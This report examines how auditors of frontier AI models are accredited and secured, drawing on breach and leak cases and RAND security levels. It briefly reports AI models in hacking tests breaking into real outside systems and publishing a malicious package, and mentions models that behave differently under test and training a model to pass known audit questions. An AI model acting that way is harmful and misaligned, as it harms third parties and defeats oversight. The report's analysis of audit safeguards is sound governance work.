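Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it cannot, the audit may not go ahead until the two sides agree on access. They must also agree on safeguards for whatever the auditors do see. A developer could therefore obtain a certificate without showing anyone its code, which is good for security but limits what the certificate can prove.

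### Who holds accreditation now

At least ten certification bodies hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 as of December 2026. ANAB accredited Schellman (2024) first, in September 2024, and DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), BSI (2026), ControlCase and Perry Johnson Registrars have since announced ANAB accreditation. In Britain, UKAS accredited BSI first, followed by ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026), LRQA and TÜV UK (UKAS, *Schedule of Accreditation*, 2026). MHM Advisory holds the first Canadian accreditation.

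The true total is probably higher, because each country's accreditor keeps its own directory and more firms are waiting for accreditation. UKAS alone had 19 applicants in September 2025, and ANAB still lists several applications for 42001, including one from TÜV SÜD America.

Some of these approvals predate 42006, the standard that now governs them. ANAB accredited Schellman ten months before the standard was published. The Standards Council of Canada used a draft to accredit MHM Advisory, which was moving to the final text in September 2025. A buyer should ask whether the accreditor has since assessed the certifier against the published standard, and should confirm any claim of accreditation in the accreditor's own directory. ANAB has posted a notice that it has no affiliation with an organisation called AQAI.

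### What a 42001 certificate leaves out

A 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says the standard "does not certify products or services". 42006 requires the certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the holder to label its products, processes or services. A certificate may also cover only part of a company's AI. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four named services, so customers could not learn from it how Amazon managed the rest of its AI.

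The auditors check that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and follows its own procedures. They are not required to test whether a model can help someone make a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Anthropic received a 42001 certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. METR's red-teaming exercise, published in March 2026, found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic. The certificate could still have been sound, because a management-system audit would not normally include attempted break-ins.

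Canada's pilot led its organisers to a similar view. Sartoretto reports that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that high-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria, like those for food safety and timber tracing. No such accredited scheme appears to exist for frontier models.

Brown (2026), who works at the audit firm BABL AI, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that AI auditors should instead borrow ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for examining things other than financial accounts. Under this standard, an independent practitioner tests a specific claim about an AI system against stated criteria and gives an opinion with one of two levels of assurance. "Reasonable assurance" is a positive opinion that the claim holds. "Limited assurance" means only that the practitioner found nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A buyer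 who sees "assurance" in a report should find out which level it refers to.

The EU has already tried this approach in the audits that its Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. According to Brown, the accounting firms handled procedure well but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any agreed criteria existed and each firm had to write its own. BABL AI lobbied for the EU to use the accountants' model, so Brown has no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's problems. An auditor of a frontier model would face the same difficulty with higher stakes, and a well-structured opinion is of little use if the auditor and the client have chosen an easy test.

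### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) created a separate kind of approval, under which a member state can designate a testing or certification organisation as a "notified body" that may assess high-risk AI systems before they go on sale.

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may have helped to design the system, and they may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The body must permanently have enough staff with knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI, and must bind its staff and subcontractors to confidentiality. It must also meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", which the article does not define. Applicants usually prove that they meet these conditions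 with an accreditation certificate, but the European Union lets those without one submit other documents.

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated. The European Commission must keep a public list, where buyers can check any claim of designation. The available evidence suggests slow progress. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in July 2025, a week before the deadline for naming the authorities that run the system. BSI was still going through evaluation when it announced its British and Dutch accreditations in November 2025. The Commission listed delays in designating assessment bodies among its reasons for amending the Act, and planned guidelines on the competence these bodies need.

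The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from July 2026 and postponed the rules that would give notified bodies most of their work. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on designating notified bodies; duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
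| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act; enforcement begins, including against makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management.

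None of this applies directly to frontier models. A notified body assesses a finished system for a particular use, and providers may assess their own systems for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. A notified body with long experience of AI in X-ray machines may have no one who has tested a general-purpose model's hacking ability.

### Who may evaluate a frontier model in the EU

For general-purpose models the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have its most capable models evaluated by qualified outsiders as well as its own staff, with some exceptions. To qualify, external evaluators need:

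- significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if they will see any

This is one of the few official texts to make an evaluator's own security a condition of the work. It sets no technical standard for "appropriate" security, and the developer decides whether an evaluator meets the condition. The EU keeps no register of approved evaluators. A developer that searches in good time and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without an outside evaluation, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a developer with very demanding security terms could end up with no evaluator.

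The Commission can also choose evaluators itself. Its enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The experts must have current scientific or technical knowledge of AI, be independent of every AI provider and be able to work carefully and objectively.

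The Commission will probably need outside experts, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Requiring these experts to be independent of every provider could rule out many of the best candidates, since the people with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it under contract to the companies that make them.

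Neither route is likely to lead to accreditation soon. An accreditor needs a standard to assess against, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### The UK begins with the profession

The UK has a large market for AI assurance but few ways to judge the companies that sell it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the market, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it.

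The department chose to build up the profession first, with professional certification as a later goal, rather than start by certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. According to Brown, its main commitments are an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that would draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future AI assurance profession.

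The argument for certifying people first is that certifying a process or accrediting a firm requires an agreed standard, which most kinds of AI assurance lack. Practitioners can agree sooner on ethics and necessary skills, and good skills remain useful when testing methods change. The drawback is that a developer could not use a register of qualified people, even a rigorous one, to check whether a practitioner's employer has a secure network or who owns the firm.

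In May 2026 Brown reported that the department was funding pilots, but still described the code and skills framework as tasks for the consortium. The official website now labels the roadmap as the work of a previous government, so its future is uncertain. Accreditation has moved faster in the one area that already had a standard. UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* announced the end of the 42001 pilot, and accreditation is now part of UKAS's routine work.

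### Personal certificates

Individuals can already buy several qualifications in AI auditing, some of them based on ISO/IEC 42001. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the 42001 "Lead Auditor" and "Lead Implementer" certificates from PECB (2026), a training and certification company, and ANAB has accredited similar ones from TRECCERT. This accreditation means that an outside body has checked how the company examines candidates, under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024.

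These exams mostly test knowledge of the standard and of audit method. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, marketing material for another such certificate, lists the clauses of 42001, its controls, the two stages of an audit and 30 practice scenarios. It says each step towards the qualification takes "weeks, not years".

Other certificates are broader. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI audit, and its exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems and audit techniques. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tests candidates on AI law and on governing the development and use of AI. BABL AI offers a certificate in auditing algorithms. These certificates are reasonable evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and the rules, but none appears to require candidates to find a hidden capability in a frontier model or get past a developer's monitoring.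 A record of published work is therefore better evidence of skill in capability testing and red-teaming.

### Whether any of them test security or ownership

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to testing both, although its designers had other problems in mind. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to have processes and, where applicable, equipment and facilities for handling confidential information securely. That requirement sets no technical level, so an accreditor could pass a firm whose defences would stop a careless employee but not a foreign intelligence service.

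The same standard lists ownership first among the possible threats to a certifier's impartiality, and requires certifiers to examine their finances and sources of income. An accreditor would object to a firm that certified its own wholly owned subsidiary. But the test is whether ownership could bias an audit, and a hostile government that secretly owned a certifier might want the certifier's audits to be honest, because honest work would win more clients and therefore more access to confidential material.

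| Credential | Tests the auditor's security? | Tests the auditor's ownership? |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for 42001 certification | Partly; secure handling of client information, with no set technical level | Partly; as a threat to impartiality, not for foreign control |
| EU notified body | Partly; "suitable" cybersecurity, undefined | Partly; for ties to the provider, its competitors and others with a stake in the system |
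| External evaluator under the EU code | Partly; the developer judges the evaluator's protocols | No |
| Expert whom the Commission appoints | No set test; a duty of confidentiality | Only for independence from AI providers |
| UK roadmap | Neither yet | Neither yet |
| Personal certificates | No | No |

A developer considering an accredited certifier can still use the ownership rule. The certifier must keep a written analysis of the threats to its impartiality and be able to show how it deals with them. The developer can ask to see the part on owners and income, and has good reason to look further if the certifier refuses or has left its owners out.

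## How a compromised audit firm could harm the developer and the public

A firm could hold any of the credentials available today and still have poor security, a disloyal employee or an owner with an agenda. Secrets could then leak through the firm, intruders could use its connection to get into the developer's systems, or someone could distort its findings. Each of these harms requires different access, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others. Denying an auditor access to the model's weights, for example, does not prevent a dishonest report.

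### What each kind of damage requires

Theft of the model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. A rival would gain a model it had not paid to train, and a hostile government or criminal group could use it for attacks. But thieves can get the weights through an auditor only if the auditor has a copy or can make one, and few auditors seem to have that access.

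Knowledge of a developer's methods is much easier to take. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four grades of sensitivity. The top grade covers model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, and ranks above even the keys to unreleased models. An auditor can learn this information from a document or an interview without copying a file. Competing developers would gain most, since they have the staff and computers to use a new training method immediately.

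A stolen list of unrepaired flaws would mainly help criminals or an intelligence service, and a thief could get it from the auditor's notes or draft report alone. The list loses its value as the developer fixes the flaws, but until then the public is at risk too, particularly if the flaws are in the safeguards that stop a model from helping people make weapons.

Some intruders will want things that the auditor never receives, and to reach them they would need the auditor's working account, approved device or key to an unreleased model. Thieves could use this access, and so could saboteurs who wanted to tamper with a model or its monitoring. The damage depends on how much the auditor can access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests that the company runs on dedicated machines, with no access to its sensitive internal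 systems or customer data. Auditors who work inside a developer, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI, usually need more access than that. Making them use the developer's own devices makes it harder to carry material away, but it also gives a dishonest auditor legitimate access to the developer's systems.

Anyone who can influence which tests the auditor runs, what the report says or who signs it could distort the findings without access to any secrets. A developer with a model to sell would gain from a lenient report, as would its investors, while a rival would gain from a harsh one, and so might a foreign government that wanted to slow the developer down. The public could end up exposed to a dangerous model or lose the use of a safe one. An auditor could distort the findings without forging anything, by skipping an awkward test or calling a serious weakness minor, and readers of a heavily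 redacted report would have little chance of noticing. Someone at the firm could also tell the developer in advance what the tests will be, without changing the report.

### Break-ins from outside

Outside intruders are the best-known cause of such losses, and even firms that sell security advice can be breached. Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms and a leading security consultancy, acknowledged in September 2017 that an attacker had accessed its email. According to Deloitte (2017), the attacker used compromised account credentials to reach one cloud-based email platform, targeted a small fraction of the messages on it and affected "very few" clients.

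Deloitte counted six affected clients, but others described a much larger breach. Fortune's *Here’s How Many Deloitte Clients Were Impacted by Hacking* (2017) relayed a Guardian report that the server held emails of some 350 clients, including US government agencies. An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the intruders had reached the entire email database and every administrator account, and that the breach dated back to at least autumn 2016. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as "affected", since an intruder can have access to hundreds of clients' emails and open only a few. Deloitte had a reputation to protect, but it based its account on a review of the logs with outside specialists.

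The attacker's aim matters more to AI developers than the number of clients. Deloitte concluded that the attacker was "specifically focused on obtaining active credentials", meaning login details that still worked. The attacker was therefore probably looking for a way into other systems, possibly including clients'.

At the start of April 2026, Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a major breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, linked it to malicious code that a hacking group had planted in LiteLLM, a widely used software library for connecting applications to AI services. An extortion gang claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It is unclear how much of this belonged to the AI developers, because reports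 that the thieves got customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. Meta nevertheless suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

The attacks on METR in March and May 2026 are the closest known cases at an AI auditor. In March, thieves stole a key from a server that a researcher had set up personally. The researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, and METR learned about them from a tip-off. The attackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models.

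The May incident could have led to a serious loss, even though the attackers failed. The database behind the exposed connection was supposed to hold results from public models only, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never found it, though they had probed the same connection in passing.

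### Disloyal and coerced employees

An employee with access does not need to break in and usually knows which files matter. In the best-documented case, the disloyal employees were audit inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, and KPMG wanted better results. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what followed.

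In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) team that inspected it. The official brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the criteria for choosing them and the points inspectors would focus on. The official later testified that a superior at KPMG had advised the official to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". A second PCAOB employee passed on documents while seeking a job at KPMG, and a third leaked inspection plans in 2016 and 2017, according to a separate SEC order.

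Using the 2016 list, KPMG staff revised the working papers of audits the firm had already signed off, and its inspection results improved substantially. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A developer that learned an auditor's test questions in advance could similarly train a model to pass them.

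The criminal cases later collapsed. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that prosecutors had charged wire fraud, which requires the theft of "property". After a 2022 ruling in another case, they conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's confidential information was property. That reasoning may not help someone who leaks a company's trade secrets, but it could help staff who leak inspection plans from a public body that accredits AI auditors.

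A PwC Australia partner signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury in December 2013 and took part in its consultations on laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. The Parliament of Australia's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations* found that the partner deliberately shared Treasury's confidential plans with colleagues in Australia and overseas. The aim was to help clients avoid up to A$180 million a year in tax. PwC earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of this work, according to the Accounting Times.

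The tax office noticed in April 2016 that companies were working to avoid the new law, but it did not identify a possible breach of confidentiality until late 2017. Thousands of legal privilege claims over PwC's internal documents held up its inquiries. Parliament of Australia's *Timeline of events relevant to the committee's inquiry into the PwC matter* shows that the same partner signed a third confidentiality agreement in February 2018. A developer that relies on an auditor's signed promise could wait just as long to learn that someone had broken it.

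Auditors who work for competitors also face the temptation to misuse one client's secrets, which recently caused a scandal at KPMG Australia. *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in June that KPMG staff had shared sensitive information about Optus, a telecoms company, with colleagues bidding to audit its rival Telstra. By then, the corporate regulator had opened a formal investigation into three partners (*KPMG Australia faces probe by corporate regulator*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). After more revelations in July, KPMG sacked a partner and stopped taking on new state government work (*KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner*, Accounting Today, 2026). An auditor working for both OpenAI and Anthropic would hold secrets about each company that the other would find useful.

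Contractors' staff can also give outsiders access to a developer's systems. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, another supplier. The Next Web reported that Anthropic told Bloomberg it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

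Nobody has reported coercion in any of these cases. Coercion might be harder to detect than greed, because a hostile government could pressure an employee through relatives living under its rule, even if the employee had no debts, grudge or wish to leave the job.

### Pressure from owners and funders

Owners and funders may be able to exploit an audit firm without stealing anything. A large shareholder could ask for confidential reports as part of ordinary business, or help choose the managers who decide what goes into a report. A funder could threaten to withdraw its money.

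None of the cases above shows an outside owner distorting an audit, so this cause has the least evidence. It would also leave the fewest traces, since a manager who softens a paragraph to please an investor doesn't trigger a security alert. The accounting scandals do show that financial pressure inside a firm can lead to misconduct. KPMG's senior staff wanted better inspection results, and PwC's partner wanted new clients.

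Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must be free of commercial and political influence. They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the industry, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

An auditor can also depend on a developer for more than fees. The usage credits that thieves stole from METR were a gift from the developer whose models METR used them to run. There is no sign that the gift affected METR's findings, but an auditor that needs a lot of computing would struggle to replace such credits if the developer withdrew them after a harsh report.

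### What is known about AI audit firms

No AI audit firm is publicly known to have lost a developer's weights or training methods, given intruders a way into a developer's systems, or slanted its findings to please an owner. The most serious known harm from an AI auditor's work resulted from a mistake and affected bystanders.

The mistake was leaving the internet connection open in Irregular's hacking tests, which often use models with their usual safeguards switched off. It affected other developers besides OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that in six of them Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.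 Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents before the review. Models from Meta also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that anyone breached customer systems or leaked customer data. It traces the incidents to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three, so the two companies seem to disagree about how far the problem spread. Anthropic accepts part of the blame because both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests.

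The older cases are good evidence that professional rules, a famous name and a signed agreement do not reliably protect secrets, but poor evidence of how often an AI auditor would fail. Deloitte had more than 263,000 staff in 2017, so it had far more accounts to attack than a firm of 40, but also far more money to defend them. In the PCAOB case, the secrets leaked from a regulator to an audit firm. In the PwC case, the partner was advising a government rather than auditing a client. Mercor serves the same developers as the AI auditors do, but it supplies training data and would not normally see a developer's security plans.

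These are also only the cases that came to light. PwC's partner used the tax plans to win clients, which left a trail for the authorities to follow, but a government that stole a training method could use it for years without showing anyone.

### Firm A

The risks can be hard to see in an ordinary-looking company. Firm A is an imaginary audit firm with these features:

- It has 40 staff, 12 of whom see audit material.
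- It uses one subcontractor, for cloud services.
- It has a security certificate that covers only its head office.
- A fund holds 18 percent of its shares, and a Chinese state investor holds 60 percent of that fund.

Each of these facts gives a developer something to check, though none proves that Firm A has done anything wrong. If Firm A keeps audit material with its cloud subcontractor, the certificate does not cover the place an intruder would most want to reach. Twelve people are few enough to vet carefully, but vetting them helps only if the other 28 cannot open the files.

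The ownership is harder to judge. The Chinese state investor holds 60 percent of a fund that owns 18 percent of Firm A, which gives it an indirect stake of 10.8 percent (0.18 × 0.60). Its influence may be larger or smaller than that stake. If the investor controls the fund, it can direct the votes attached to all 18 percent of the shares, but if the fund's managers decide alone, it may direct none of them. Who controls the votes depends on the fund's own agreements, which Firm A's list of shareholders would not show. Firm A's managers might not know either.

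### One auditor for six developers, or six auditors

Suppose six developers could either all hire Firm A as their auditor or each hire a different firm. Assume every audit firm has a 3 percent chance of a breach in any year, and that a breach exposes all of the firm's clients. The 3 percent is invented for the arithmetic, because too few cases are known to estimate a real figure.

If six developers use separate audit firms, and each firm has a 3 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 16.7 percent (1 − 0.97⁶). If they share one firm, the chance is only 3 percent, but a breach would expose all six developers. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.18 a year in both cases (6 × 0.03).

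| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer is exposed | Chance that all six are exposed | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms with independent risks | 16.7% | Less than one in a billion | 0.18 |
| Six firms with some shared risk | 12.4% | About 1% | 0.18 |
| One shared firm | 3% | 3% | 0.18 |

Sharing an auditor therefore makes losses rarer but larger, while the average loss stays the same. Each developer faces a 3 percent risk either way, so a purely self-interested developer has no reason here to care whether its rivals use the same firm. The choice does matter to the public, and which arrangement is better depends on what the auditor holds.

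If auditors held model weights, it might be safer for all six developers to share one firm. A hostile government that stole one frontier model would already have most of what it wanted, so the priority would be to prevent even one theft, which is much less likely with a single firm. Separate firms look better for protecting lists of unrepaired flaws, because an attacker who could strike six developers at once would do more damage than one who struck them years apart. They also look better for guarding against manipulated findings, because someone who controlled the only auditor could favour one developer over the other five, and there would be no second auditor's work to compare.

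The figures for six firms in the first row assume that breaches at different firms are independent. Real firms often use the same software and cloud companies. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM, and Nolan recalls that in 2023 a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, led to breaches at hundreds of organisations. The middle row shows the effect of a modest overlap. It keeps each firm's total risk at 3 percent but assumes a 1 percent chance each year that a common supplier fails and exposes all six firms together. The chance that all six developers are exposed at once then rises from practically zero to about a third of the chance with a single shared auditor.

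Irregular's trouble shows the risk of several developers depending on one tester. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) called this dependence a single point of failure. The article wrongly includes OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face among Irregular's tests, but its argument holds without that case. Hiring different testers would not have removed the risk entirely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own testing, after deliberately giving a model internet access.

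The example also assumes that a shared firm is as easy to breach as a small one. A firm with six developers' secrets would attract more attackers, but it would also have six clients' fees to spend on security. The expected number of exposed developers would fall to 0.12 if the extra money cut the firm's yearly risk to 2 percent, and rise to 0.30 if the extra attention raised the risk to 5 percent. A breach also might not expose every client, because the firm could keep each developer's material in a separate system with its own staff.

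Finally, the example assumes each developer has one auditor, but OpenAI has named four organisations for its embedded assessments. If each auditor had the same assumed 3 percent annual risk of a breach, and the risks were independent, a developer with four auditors would have an 11.5 percent chance each year that at least one suffers a breach. The extra auditors' different skills may still justify using them, and a developer can reduce the added risk by giving each auditor only the material its tests require.

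## Checking an audit firm's own security

An auditor that holds a developer's secret should protect it at least as well as the developer is required to. The developer's expensive defences do little good if a thief can take the same file from the auditor's badly configured server. This rule settles most questions about an audit firm's security, but it is too strict for some auditors and too lenient for others.

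### Where the rule is too strict or too weak

Holding every evaluator to the developer's full security standard is too strict for auditors that can only query a model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that most outside evaluations of frontier models have relied on this kind of access. Such an auditor never has the model's weights, so it doesn't need the guarded data centres where a developer keeps them. It does need to protect its keys, as the theft from METR showed. The full standard would shut out small research groups that could do little damage, and whose work may be more useful than their limited access suggests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing power may make critical audits possible even where a company resists giving deeper access to its model.

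The rule can be too weak to protect knowledge of training methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, notes that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An auditor could match every technical defence around the developer's weights and still leak a training method through casual conversation, particularly if its staff soon move to a rival developer.

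The rule also falls short for a firm with several clients, which should protect all their files to the standard of the most demanding client, and perhaps higher. Nor does it cover the secrets an auditor must keep from the developer, such as test questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the audited company cannot watch the tests, so that it cannot train its models to pass them. Such an environment will be hard to arrange for an auditor that does all its work on the developer's devices.

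### Six steps, starting with a list of secrets

A developer can check an audit firm in six steps:

1. List everything the firm will hold, including keys, notes and draft findings.
2. Decide how much protection each item needs.
3. Read the firm's certificates to see which offices, systems and dates they cover.
4. Test whether the controls work.
5. Follow the data to every subcontractor.
6. Agree in writing on breach notice and deletion.

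The order matters because nobody can judge a certificate without knowing what it is supposed to protect. A developer that asks for certificates first, as many purchasing departments do, may approve a firm because of a certificate that covers the wrong computers.

The most useful scale for the second step comes from RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts. The report lists 38 ways to steal model weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

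| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

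Each level includes the measures required at the levels below it and adds its own. SL2, for example, includes hardware security keys for sensitive actions, a log of those actions, outside security reviews and a check on suppliers. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. An auditor whose staff will see training methods therefore needs something closer to SL3.

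RAND called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a firm that advertises itself as "SL3 certified" should have to explain who certified it and against what standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into a detailed standard. RAND's 2026 report has a separate set of five levels for training methods, and these suit an auditor that will never have access to model weights.

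As of 2026, no leading developer appears to have published which RAND security level it meets, so its auditor can't simply be held to the same published level. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate of the industry's level because the true one is "not publicly stated anywhere". IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, which implies that nobody has reached it yet. The auditor will have to ask its client which level it meets, and the contract should state the protection required rather than refer to "the developer's own standard", which may be vague or low.

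The following pairings are a starting point based on judgement, since neither RAND nor any regulator appears to have set levels for AI audit firms.

| What the firm will hold | Protection to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Key to a public model | SL1, with a spending limit and alerts | Theft costs money, but the developer can cancel the key |
| Key to an unreleased model or one without safeguards | SL2, with the developer logging every use | A thief gets dangerous capabilities until someone notices |
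| Internal risk reports and notes on training methods | SL3, with few readers | Nobody can cancel knowledge, and an insider can simply remember it |
| List of unrepaired flaws | SL3, with deletion once the developer has fixed them | The list is most valuable while it is new |
| Model weights | The developer's own level or higher | Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the better choice is to hold none |

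### What the common certificates prove

Audit firms usually answer questions about their own security with a SOC 2 report, a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) or a claim that they meet NIST SP 800-171 (a US government list of security requirements).

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An accounting firm found suitable controls in place on one date | Whether anyone followed them afterwards |
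| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | An accounting firm found that the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months | Systems outside the report's description, and sometimes the suppliers' controls |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body found that the firm manages security risks systematically within a stated scope | Offices and systems outside that scope, and whether a skilled attacker could get in |
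| Claim to meet NIST SP 800-171 | The firm meets 110 specific requirements, if someone independent has checked | Any proof, if the firm assessed itself |

A developer reading an audit firm's SOC 2 report should check the scope first, because the firm chooses which systems the report includes and which of five subjects it covers. TechInformed lists these subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report on security and availability may contain little about how the firm keeps clients' documents confidential. SOC 2 reports also list the controls that failed during the period, so the developer should ask for the whole report and not accept a badge on a website. If the firm has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the developer should also request the "statement of applicability", in which the firm lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others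 out.

NIST SP 800-171 is more specific than either, but it has no certificate of its own. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledges that the department had mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, and had sent government assessors only in some cases. The requirements protect sensitive but unclassified government information. They don't mention model weights, and a determined intelligence service could still breach a firm that met all 110 of them.

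### The Delve allegations

A certificate with the right scope could still be worthless if nobody did the work behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous former client of Delve, a start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain security certificates, accused it of faking them. The client's post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and relied on Indian "certification mills" that operated behind American shell companies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported a further allegation that different clients received identical audit reports.

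Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, the company said that it does not carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates, and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes the founders calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, and several clients have moved to competitors. Neither fact proves the allegations, since customers and investors often leave a company in trouble before anyone has established what happened.

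One of the companies involved, LiteLLM, makes the software library through which attackers reached Mercor, the supplier of AI training data. When attackers published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March, LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its software publishing system, and said that release passwords stored there had made the damage worse. A thorough examiner might have objected to the stored passwords, but even an honest certificate would not have ruled out an attack through a trusted supplier. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it has completed a new examination with an independent auditor.

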